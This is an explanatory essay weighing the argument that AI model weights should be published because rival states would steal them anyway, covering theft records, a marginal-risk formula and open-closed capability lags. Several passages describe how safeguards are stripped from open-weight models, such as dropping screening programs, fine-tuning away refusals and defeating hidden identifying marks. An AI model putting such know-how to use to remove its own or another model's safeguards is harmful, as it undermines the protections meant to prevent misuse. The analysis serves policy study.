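# The "They Will Steal It Anyway" Argument for Releasing AI Model Weights

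## Model weights, open release and theft

Some companies that train large AI models publish them for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own machines and sell access. One argument for publishing is that rival states can steal whatever the companies hold back, so secrecy burdens only honest users and publishing gives those states little they couldn't already get. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the best-known version of this argument in an open letter in July 2024. Judging it requires some knowledge of what a thief or downloader would obtain and who could use it.

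Someone who stole a model would have a very large set of numbers, called its weights. These start out close to random. During training, a program feeds the model large amounts of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and they contain everything the model has learned. To answer a question, a computer converts the words into numbers, runs them through a long chain of multiplications and additions with the weights, and converts the result back into words, a fragment at a time. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are stored in a file that can be copied like any other.

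An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Newspapers often loosely call open-weight models "open source", although most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private, and some attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models.

People use a closed model through its developer's service, most simply a chat application. Many developers also let customers' own software send requests to the model, and a few let customers fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own examples. In every case, the request goes to machines that the developer controls or rents, and the customer receives only the output.

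### What a copy of the weights allows

Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on owned or rented machines with no connection to the developer, which is the main attraction for many lawful users. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts published models, investigated a break-in in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff analysed the attack with an open-weight model on their own infrastructure, which kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials inside the company.

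The holder can also change the model. Fine-tuning can adapt it to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes without the developer's consent, and it can also remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add separate programs that screen what goes in and what comes out. A person running a private copy can leave out the screening programs. Removing the trained refusals takes a little more work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo them, and that the model itself will produce those examples when prompted. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of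 computing time. Both documents find the safeguards weak, although the committees want American firms to stop relying on Chinese open-weight models, while the framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models.

Removing a model's safeguards, however, exposes only what the model has already learned. Developers can leave less to expose by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering was ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. They also note that OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models for harm and reported that these stayed below its threshold for high capability. Even after filtering, a model can still reason with a dangerous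 fact it never learned if the user supplies it in the prompt.

Anyone who holds the model file can also give it away, altered or not, under any name. The House Homeland Security Committee stresses that such derivatives are hard to trace, since a model that someone has adapted, renamed and built into another product keeps the original's behaviour with no disclosure of where it came from.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on the motives of possible thieves, Banerjee observes that the weights reveal a model's architecture (how its layers fit together) but little about how the developer trained it. A thief could strip the model and use it, including for AI research, but would not learn from the weights how to build the next one. Banerjee allows an exception for a model trained on the company's internal documents, because the thief could question it about them. He adds that anyone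 able to take the weights has probably taken many of the training secrets too.

### Why publication is final

A developer that keeps a model's weights closed can still release them later, but it cannot undo a release. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers. Removal does little against a determined person, because anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. A developer that changes its mind can therefore withhold only later models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in November 2026 Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. Earlier Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, and the change does not remove those copies.

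Flaws are also harder to fix once a model's weights are public. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a closed model, its developer can fix the version on its own machines, and every customer gets the correction at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people adopt it, and anyone who finds the flaw useful has no reason to switch.

Once a model's weights leave the developer's control, the developer can no longer see how people use them. The operator of a closed service receives every request, so it can look for patterns of abuse, limit how fast an account sends requests, and close the account. None of this works on a copy running on someone else's servers, where the developer sees no requests and has no accounts to close. Developers can hide identifying marks in published weights to help investigators recognise derivatives later, but Tse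 and colleagues concede that a competent adversary can defeat the marks with some effort. Licences forbid certain uses, but those terms are often missing from altered versions that other people upload. These admissions deserve some credit, since Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release looking manageable.

In some respects, closed models differ from open ones only in degree. Users regularly get around closed models' refusals, and Tse and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning services some companies sell can override safeguards too. A provider also sees only the requests and may know little about what customers do with the answers, but it still has a chance to notice misuse and respond.

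Some of that control remains when people use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which runs published models for customers on its own hardware. The host can monitor and exclude users much as a closed developer can, but its customers can switch to running the same model through another host or on their own machines.

### Who could use the file

A file of weights is useless without computers to run it. Developers have already published models with one trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a model of that size takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone requires thirteen chips (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). Using half a byte per weight reduces quality somewhat but lowers the number to seven, which fits in a standard eight-chip server. That server can handle a modest number of users at once. A service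 for millions needs thousands of chips and engineers who can keep them working together.

What an actor can do with a copy therefore depends on its hardware and staff. Four groups matter for the argument about theft.

| Group | Who belongs to it | What it must add to the file |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier states | States with the intelligence services and money to attack the best-defended companies | Little for a few priority uses; very many chips for use across an economy |
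| Other states | Governments without those means | Data-centre capacity, owned or rented, and a team of engineers |
| Non-state actors | Criminal groups, terrorist groups and individuals without a state's resources | Rented servers and some skill, or a version that someone else has prepared |
| Benign users | Firms, universities, security teams and others with lawful purposes | The same hardware and skill, or a hosting company that supplies both |

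Even a top-tier state can lack the chips to use a stolen model widely. China is the usual example of a state that might steal American models, and according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly sixteen times China's AI computing power. A shortage on that scale would hardly stop an intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory from running a stolen model for its own staff, but it would hamper a government that wanted the model in every ministry and factory. Banerjee argues similarly that Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price if it sold access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

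The obstacle is more serious for everyone else, though it varies with the size of the model and the task. Tse and colleagues sort potential users by ability into four groups: ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published tricks; skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single server; professional teams, who can fully retrain and re-engineer it; and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. They conclude that misuse of the largest models is mainly a concern with well-resourced actors, because running and altering such models takes substantial hardware and expertise.

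Their own analysis weakens that conclusion. A professional team needs to remove a model's safeguards only once. It can then publish the altered model for people without that skill to download and run. They still need hardware, but that barrier is lower than it looks, since cloud companies rent servers by the hour and a criminal who wants a few hundred answers does not need a data centre. This does not establish how much criminals have actually used open-weight models.

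Benign users face the same costs, and most of them pay. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the short-term rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, as American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. Their uses included customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. A university department or a small security team has less to spend and may use a smaller model that runs on machines it already owns.

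### The public record on theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. They did not find this reassuring, citing research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-funded attackers. Some developers have promised to secure their weights against crime syndicates and disloyal insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Some improvements, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

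The record has grown since then but still includes no clear case of theft from a leading developer. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, that few cases of stolen weights are known, but names none.

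Much of what officials call theft is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of using this method to extract capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. A distiller sends questions to the closed service, collects the answers, and uses them to train a model that imitates the original in some respects. The original weights never leave the developer. The House Homeland Security Committee writes of "stolen intelligence" in connection with distillation, and a reader could easily mistake the phrase for evidence that China already holds the weights of American models.

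The closest case to a confirmed theft is that of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open-weight models for business customers and was breached twice in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, and that the second came through an outside cloud provider that Fireworks used for development. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the company's notice of 9 November listed model weights and datasets among the compromised material. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, ties the weights to the second breach, whereas UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, says intruders accessed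 "partially created" models in the first.

Either way, outsiders reached weights that their owners had not published, and in at least one of the two break-ins the outsiders were criminals with no known state backing. But Fireworks is a hosting company that mostly runs public models, and the private weights on its systems were probably customers' adapted versions of those models. None of the accounts mentions the weights of a leading closed model.

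The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no state has secretly stolen model weights. A company may not notice that someone has copied a file, or may prefer not to announce it. A government that had stolen a leading model would also have reasons to stay silent. Banerjee expects that exposure would harm the government diplomatically and prompt developers to tighten their security.

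## The argument and its premises

The argument for publishing relies on a prediction that the weights will be stolen and does not require a confirmed theft. Advocates usually make it in a few sentences and leave several steps unstated.

### How its advocates put it

Zuckerberg published his letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on 23 July 2024, together with the Llama 3.1 family of models. The largest had 405 billion weights, and Meta presented it as the first open model to match the best closed ones. Much of the letter dealt with other matters, such as the history of the Linux operating system and Meta's complaints about Apple, but one passage answered people who wanted American companies to close their models to keep them from China. According to the South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI to maintain US lead*, Zuckerberg wrote that this "will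 not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies".

His reasons were that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model small enough to fit on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal, and that most technology companies are far from making such theft harder. If all models were closed, he expected that the leading ones would be held by "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries", Time magazine reported, while startups, universities and small businesses missed out. He added that restricting American developers to closed models made it more likely that the United States would not lead at all.

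Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, endorsed the passage immediately. *The Illusion of Open Source AI*, a rebuttal by McKay that appeared the day after the letter, quotes Thompson's view that China "almost certainly has access to all of Silicon Valley's most advanced technology". Zuckerberg had said only that closing models would fail to keep them from China, and the passage McKay quotes offers no evidence for Thompson's stronger claim. Thompson saw little point in trying to undo China's access and wanted the United States to win by innovating faster, which he thought required more openness.

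The investor Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI companies, made a related claim about secrecy. In April 2026 the firm posted a summary of a podcast episode, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), according to which Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion". The wording is the firm's and may be blunter than what Horowitz said. The claim treats employees' nationality as evidence that they pass on secrets, which it isn't. It also blurs the loss of know-how with the loss of weights. Employees can carry know-how in their heads but not weights, so a company could lose its methods and still keep its model. Horowitz's partner Marc Andreessen has likened the security of American AI laboratories to Swiss cheese, as Fortune (2024) reported.

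### What advocates argued in 2026

By the summer of 2026, prominent advocates of open weights were mostly defending them on grounds other than theft. On 24 July, twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking Washington not to restrict downloadable models. The signatories argued that open weights give more people access to AI, increase competition, and let customers control their own data and models, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Theft came up only in a remark that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail", which they offered as a reason not to assume that closed models are safe. They did not argue that this risk meant publishing weights would give up little. They wanted lawmakers to use targeted legal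 measures against unlawful extraction through distillation, so they evidently thought some protection was worth attempting.

Horowitz's stated reasons had changed too. The firm's summary of *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a podcast episode of 26 July, lists security, innovation and competition. Two days later, Zuckerberg published an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal. *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes him asking whether a few institutions or everyone would have access to superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability.

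He developed the point in August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a roughly 6,500-word essay that doesn't mention theft or espionage, even in its long section on American leadership. Zuckerberg's main concern in the essay is the balance of power. He thinks it would be dangerous if a single company, government or AI system had superintelligence, and that many people with comparable systems would check one another. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, whereas justice would improve if everyone had one.

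He comes closest to his old argument when he remarks that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months. Because this leakage keeps leads short, he now considers even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" and wants the US government to keep its export controls on chips. He does not mention espionage. He may still hold his earlier view of it, but he no longer uses it to defend open release.

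Chinese companies' own releases probably explain much of the change. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that July, on a par with the models of OpenAI and Anthropic. If Chinese companies give away models of nearly the same quality, closing American ones does less to keep such models from China, even if nobody steals anything. Commercial interests have also been present throughout. Il Foglio notes, for example, that every downloaded model needs chips to run, and Nvidia sells chips.

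None of these newer grounds depends on theft. Someone who rejects the theft argument can still favour open release for the sake of competition or wider access, but must then weigh those benefits against the harm publication does. The theft argument is meant only to show that this harm is small.

### Five premises

To get from theft to publication, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Rival states will obtain the weights of closed models.
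2. A stolen copy gives them what a published copy would, and just as soon.
3. No one else's access matters much.
4. Withholding the weights seriously burdens benign users.
5. The only choices are publishing the weights and losing them to thieves.

The conclusion is that publishing does little harm and a lot of good, so it is the better choice. Zuckerberg's letter clearly states that states can steal closed models and that small users would suffer without open ones. The other three premises usually go unstated. He contrasts open models with a world of "only closed models", which suggests that he saw no third option. Elsewhere in the letter he gives a separate answer about bad actors, which is relevant to whether other people's access matters. He does not discuss whether a stolen copy is as useful as a published one.

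Even the first premise, that rival states will steal the model, goes further than Zuckerberg's evidence, since he argued that they can do so fairly easily. A state with the means still has to choose this target over others, get in while the model is worth having, and avoid detection while it copies the file. It must do so again when the developer trains a better model. An intelligence service might manage all this every time, but its abilities alone are not enough evidence that it will.

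How easily weights can be stolen also depends on what developers do to protect them. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the blogger thezvi collected several replies to the letter, including one from the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim. Heim thought weights were easier to protect than code or ideas, because a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes is easier to block and to notice. At one byte per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up 405 gigabytes. The thief's main problem is getting the file off a guarded machine, since a large thumb drive can hold it. McKay adds that only a handful of companies can train leading models, so the poor security of "most tech companies" matters little.

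McKay also asks why China had not already stolen the leading closed models, since Chinese progress up to mid-2024 seemed to draw on open models such as Llama. This reply is weaker, because an intelligence agency could steal a model for its own use without any visible effect on its country's AI industry.

These replies weaken the claim that theft is certain, but they don't show that it is unlikely. The rest of the argument can be tested by assuming that a top-tier state will very probably succeed in stealing the weights.

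### Counting the cost

A closed model may still reach people who will misuse it, and some harm from a published model would have happened anyway. To find the marginal cost of release, one has to subtract the harm to expect if the developer withholds the weights from the harm to expect if it publishes them. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

*marginal cost = sum over actors of harm × (probability of access if published − probability of access if withheld)*

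"Harm" here means the damage an actor would do if it had the model, measured in any unit, provided the same unit is used for every actor. The two probabilities are the actor's chances of getting the model in each case.

These figures are invented only to illustrate the formula. Suppose a top-tier state would do 100 units of harm with the model and has a 0.9 chance of getting it even if the developer keeps it closed. Everyone else combined would do 20 units and has a 0.1 chance. Publishing the weights raises both chances to 1.

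- Top-tier state: 100 × (1 − 0.9) = 10
- Everyone else: 20 × (1 − 0.1) = 18
- Marginal cost of release: 10 + 18 = 28

Now suppose theft is certain. The state would have the model with or without a release, so its contribution to the marginal harm of release falls to zero. Certain theft therefore reduces the total marginal harm by only a little more than a third, to 18.

The same figures help explain the argument's appeal. The expected harm is 92 if the developer withholds the model, of which 90 comes from the state, and 120 if the developer publishes it. The developer's choice affects only the difference of 28, most of which comes from actors who had little chance of stealing the model. But because more than three-quarters of the 120 would happen either way, it is easy to conclude that secrecy achieves next to nothing.

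Whether 28 units of harm is too much depends on how much benign users gain. If they gained 25 units, publication would do slightly more harm than good at a 0.9 chance of theft. If theft were certain, the harm from publication would be 18 units, and the benefit would exceed it by 7. The theft premise can therefore change a close decision even when most of the harm remains.

Other invented figures give quite different results. Each row below changes one number from the original example.

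| What changes | State's part | Everyone else's part | Marginal cost | Cost if theft is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 18 | 28 | 18 |
| Everyone else could do only 2 units of harm | 10 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| Everyone else could do 100 units of harm | 10 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| The state could do 1,000 units of harm | 100 | 18 | 118 | 18 |
| The state has only a 0.5 chance of theft | 50 | 18 | 68 | 18 |
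| Everyone else already has a 0.9 chance of access | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

The argument works best when only a top-tier state could do serious damage with the model. If everyone else could do just 2 units of harm, certain theft reduces the harm added by publishing to 1.8 units, and it is fair to say that publishing adds little harm. The argument works equally well when everyone else would probably get an equivalent model anyway. It fails when other actors could do as much harm as the state, because certain theft then reduces the added harm only from 100 units to 90.

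If the state could do 1,000 units of harm with the weights, the likelihood of theft matters a great deal. Even a 10 per cent chance that the developer keeps the state out means that release adds 100 units of expected harm. The likelihood also falls if the state is able to steal the weights but might not do so. For a state that could do 100 units of harm, lowering the chance of theft from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the expected harm added by release from 10 units to 50.

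Publishing a model that could do little harm in anyone's hands carries little risk, whether or not states can steal it. Thezvi took roughly this view of Llama 3.1 405B. He expected its direct effects to be positive and accepted the release, but worried that Meta would apply the same reasoning to later, more dangerous models. The argument's unstated premises would matter much more for those models.

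### What the unstated premises contribute

In the example so far, a stolen copy is as useful to a state as a published one. Heim disputed this assumption, pointing out that a thief exploits a stolen technology in secret, while publication distributes it worldwide. A state concealing the theft could run the model inside its intelligence services, but would have trouble handing it to thousands of companies and universities. If the developer published the model, they could all use it openly and share their improvements.

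Suppose secrecy limits the state to 60 of its 100 units of harm. If the developer withholds the model, the expected harm from the state is 0.9 × 60 = 54. Publication raises it to 100, so the state accounts for 46 units of the marginal harm instead of 10. Even if theft is certain, the state accounts for 40 units, and everyone else still adds 18. A delay between publication and theft would increase the marginal harm in much the same way.

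Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, replied to Zuckerberg's letter in a Time article, saying that Zuckerberg had admitted hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI and then proposed "to just give it to them for free". This does not refute the argument, because giving a state the weights changes nothing if it would certainly have an equally useful copy at the same time. Miotti's objection has force to the extent that theft is less certain, slower or less useful than a download.

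Thezvi also found it odd to assume that rival states would steal the models but then keep them from everyone else. If stolen copies did spread, others would probably get access even without publication. Criminals would have the model, while honest firms and universities could hardly build their work on stolen property. Publication would then help lawful users a great deal and add little to anyone else's ability to do harm. The argument may be strongest in this situation, but it requires a leak after the theft, and a state that stole a leading model would lose much of its advantage by letting others have it.

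The assumption that there are only two choices matters because publication can be better than secrecy and still be a poor decision. In the original figures, with theft certain and publication worth 25 units to benign users, publishing gives a net gain of 25 − 18 = 7. The developer might instead give the model to vetted users, who would receive 20 of the 25 units of benefit, while everyone else's chance of access would rise from 0.1 to only 0.15. This would add 20 × 0.05 = 1 unit of expected harm, leaving a net gain of 19. The argument from theft would lead the developer to the wrong choice here because it compares publishing only with withholding.

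Developers have had such options for years. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues evaluated alternative ways of pursuing the aims of open release in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), before Zuckerberg wrote his letter. Thezvi called Zuckerberg's contrast a false choice for another reason, arguing that hardly anyone was proposing a world without open models and that the dispute was over whether to limit how capable such models may be.

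Better security is another possible response to the risk of theft, and the first that would occur to most people. Thezvi agreed with Zuckerberg that the laboratories' defences were inadequate, but concluded that the laboratories should improve them. He added that if companies really could not keep secrets, any dangerous system they built would end up in the wrong hands, so one would want to be able to prevent anyone from building it. The same forecast of theft can therefore support publishing models, guarding them better, or declining to build some of them.

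### Counterfactual possession

People have argued over this kind of reasoning since well before Llama. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full weights of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that withholding the weights was futile.

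*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) introduces the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where a would-be attacker acquires the relevant knowledge even without publication. Its probability corresponds to the second probability in the formula, the chance of access if the developer withholds the model. If that chance is high, publication makes little difference to the attacker.

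Shevlane and Dafoe describe three ways attackers might get the knowledge anyway: they work it out independently, get it from other attackers, or wait until someone else publishes it. Theft from the developer is not on their list, but it would also count. They write that anyone judging whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway should consider the whole population of wrongdoers and avoid "cherry-picking the most capable actors", and this applies equally to theft. A state may well employ people who can reproduce a result, but many others have less talent and computing power. The two Brown students were capable, so their success did not show that less skilled people would have managed the same thing, and once the students published their version, such people no longer had to try.

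Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to make the most difference to actors in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are capable enough to use what a developer publishes but not to produce it themselves. Publishing a model's weights does little for someone who lacks the skill or hardware to run it, or for a state that can build or steal an equivalent. They observe that weights in particular help people who could not afford to train the model. An argument based only on the most capable thieves leaves out the actors for whom publication makes the most difference.

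They are also wary of the claim that publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They would have researchers ignore this possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. The advice makes sense when every group can assume that someone else will publish, since the field may then release something that none of its members wanted public. It is less convincing for an American company facing Chinese competitors that it cannot influence. If those competitors will publish an equivalent model next month, ignoring that would overstate the effect of the company's own release. The company would still need good grounds for its prediction, because rivals respond to what others release.

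### Defenders and marginal risk

The formula also treats the harm an actor does as fixed, which is a simplification. Publication gives the model to people who defend against that actor as well, and accounting for this can help the case for publishing. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg responded to worries about people other than rival states by arguing that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check less well-equipped bad actors.

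Suppose that defenders with the published model could cut the state's harm from 100 units to 90 and everyone else's from 20 to 10. The expected harm from the state would then be 90 whether or not the developer published the model. Everyone else would do 10 units of harm if it were published, against an expected 2 if it were withheld, so publication would add 8 units of harm instead of 28. If theft were certain, the state would do 100 units of harm with the model withheld and 90 with it published, and publication would reduce the total harm by 2 units. Theft and defence together therefore make a much better case for publication than theft alone, provided that the defenders gain that much and could not get the model by other means.

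Both conditions are open to dispute. Miotti objected in Time that attackers need to succeed only once, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment takes years to deploy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also denies that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers, according to Il Foglio. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that the balance depends on how easily a weakness can be fixed. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user, so publicising the flaw tends to favour defence. People cannot easily stop trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, a habit criminals have already exploited by faking a chief executive's voice. Defenders may also need only early access, which a developer can give them without publishing the weights.

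Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turn the general idea into a procedure. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. An open model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little if anyone can find the same information online. Their procedure has six steps:

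1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The theft argument judges release against a baseline in which the developer keeps its model closed and a rival state has a copy anyway. Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines, and they warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safe. But the first step of their analysis is to name the attackers and their resources, since a lone hacker and a state-backed team work differently. A baseline that fits a well-funded intelligence service doesn't apply to a lone hacker, so the analyst has to assess that threat separately.

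The results of Kapoor and colleagues also don't support confident claims on either side. They examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. The studies might still have been right, but on their own they did not show that open models increased the risk to society. In their own preliminary analysis, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, and low for automated searches for software flaws. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024 and relied partly on a lack of evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find them. It is weak evidence about the risk from the far more capable models of 2026.

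Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. They add that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm will follow, because people keep modifying the model afterwards. Nobody therefore has reliable numbers to put into the formula. It can help identify which facts the argument depends on, but it cannot determine whether the benefits of a particular release outweigh its harms.

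Kapoor and colleagues also say that their method is not a complete guide to whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risks against the benefits or include what society loses when a developer withholds one. Several of them worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, yet they did not claim that a low marginal risk is enough reason to release a model.

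The choice of baseline also separates two similar claims. "They will steal it anyway" refers to one or a few states, so if it is true, release adds less risk from those states but not from anyone else. If instead an equally good model is already available to download, release adds little to what anyone can do, whether a state, a criminal or a student, even if nothing has been stolen.

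## How soon others would have the model anyway

Arguing that others will have a model anyway is of little use without an estimate of when. The invented figures above included only each actor's chance of ever getting the model, so a copy stolen next year counted the same as a download today. Developers now replace their best models every few months, and a delay that long can account for most of the difference between publishing and withholding the weights.

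### Four routes to the same capability

If a developer withholds its weights, others can still acquire the model's abilities by stealing the weights, distilling the model through the developer's service, developing an equally capable model themselves, or downloading one that someone else has published.

A state that steals a model gets all of it, including abilities that the developer's safeguards keep from paying customers. The theft can happen while the developer is still testing the model, before anyone could download it. But no one else gains from the theft unless that state passes the copy on.

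Distillation can't begin until the distiller can query the model. A developer can delay this by keeping the model off the market or selling access only to customers it has checked. The distiller then needs chips and engineers to train the imitation, which learns little about subjects the service refuses to discuss. Independent development is usually even slower and more expensive, and only a few companies and governments can attempt it.

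A rival's publication of an equally capable model supports release better than theft does, because only a published model reaches everyone with the hardware to run it. Publication is also the easiest of the four to verify, since anyone can download the model and test it, while a theft may stay secret for years.

A company can distil a closed model and then publish the result, giving everyone the abilities it extracted. American officials accuse the Chinese developer Moonshot of having done this in July 2026.

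### Dates of access

An actor's date of access is the earliest date they could get the capability by any route open to them. Publishing the weights moves this date up to the day of release. The important measure is how many months sooner each actor gets the capability as a result.

Suppose that if a developer doesn't publish a model's weights, a top-tier state will steal them one month after the model is finished, and another company will publish an equal model after four months. Publishing the weights on day one would give the state the capability one month earlier and everyone else four months earlier. If the developer waited until month four to publish, no one would get the capability earlier.

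If the theft instead takes six months, the state doesn't need to steal the model, because it can download an equally capable public one in month four. Publishing the weights on day one then gives the state that capability four months earlier, as it does everyone else.

| Developer publishes | State gains if theft takes one month | State gains if theft takes six months | Everyone else gains |
|---|---|---|---|
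| On day one | 1 month | 4 months | 4 months |
| In month two | Nothing | 2 months | 2 months |
| In month four | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Theft reduces the harm of early publication only if it happens before an equally capable model becomes public, and only with respect to the state that steals the weights. The last column stays the same however good the spies are. When theft is uncertain, the state's gain from publication lies between the two cases. If the state has an even chance of stealing the weights in month one and must otherwise wait until month four, it would get the model after 2.5 months on average (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4). Publication on day one would give it the model that much sooner.

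The example also shows why it is easier to justify publishing an old model than a new one. Once an equally capable model is public, a developer can release its own without giving anyone earlier access to that capability, whether or not a spy ever stole it. But someone has to publish first, and the date can only be forecast. Chinese companies have supplied most of the leading open-weight models, but Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model, which shows that the supply can shrink. If other developers did the same, the four months could become eight, or an equally capable open model might never appear.

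### How far open models trail

The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch's researchers combine results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model at the time was not significantly better. They counted the time since that date as the day's open-closed lag, then averaged the daily lags.

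The result depends heavily on what "significantly" means. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. An open model that was probably worse could therefore pass if chance might explain the difference. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

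The choice of rule can change the result. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5. K2.6 had not caught up under the stricter rule, but it may have under the looser one, because the uncertainty around each score spans about ten points. Anyone arguing that others already have an equal model should use the stricter figure, because the looser one marks only when the tests can no longer rule out equality.

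Epoch gives two reasons why even its own figures may be too low. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that some private tests may exaggerate it by running open models through hosting companies that serve them badly. Second, closed developers don't always release their most capable models, so the index leaves those models out. This matters especially for theft, because a spy inside a laboratory can take a model that no outsider has yet tested.

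None of this measures a specific danger, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested open and closed models on the same hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, which AISI published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Through most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months.

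The testers gave every model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as taking apart a compiled program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. The testers also had the models attack simulated company networks, which requires a long sequence of steps. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when new, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than the headline range.

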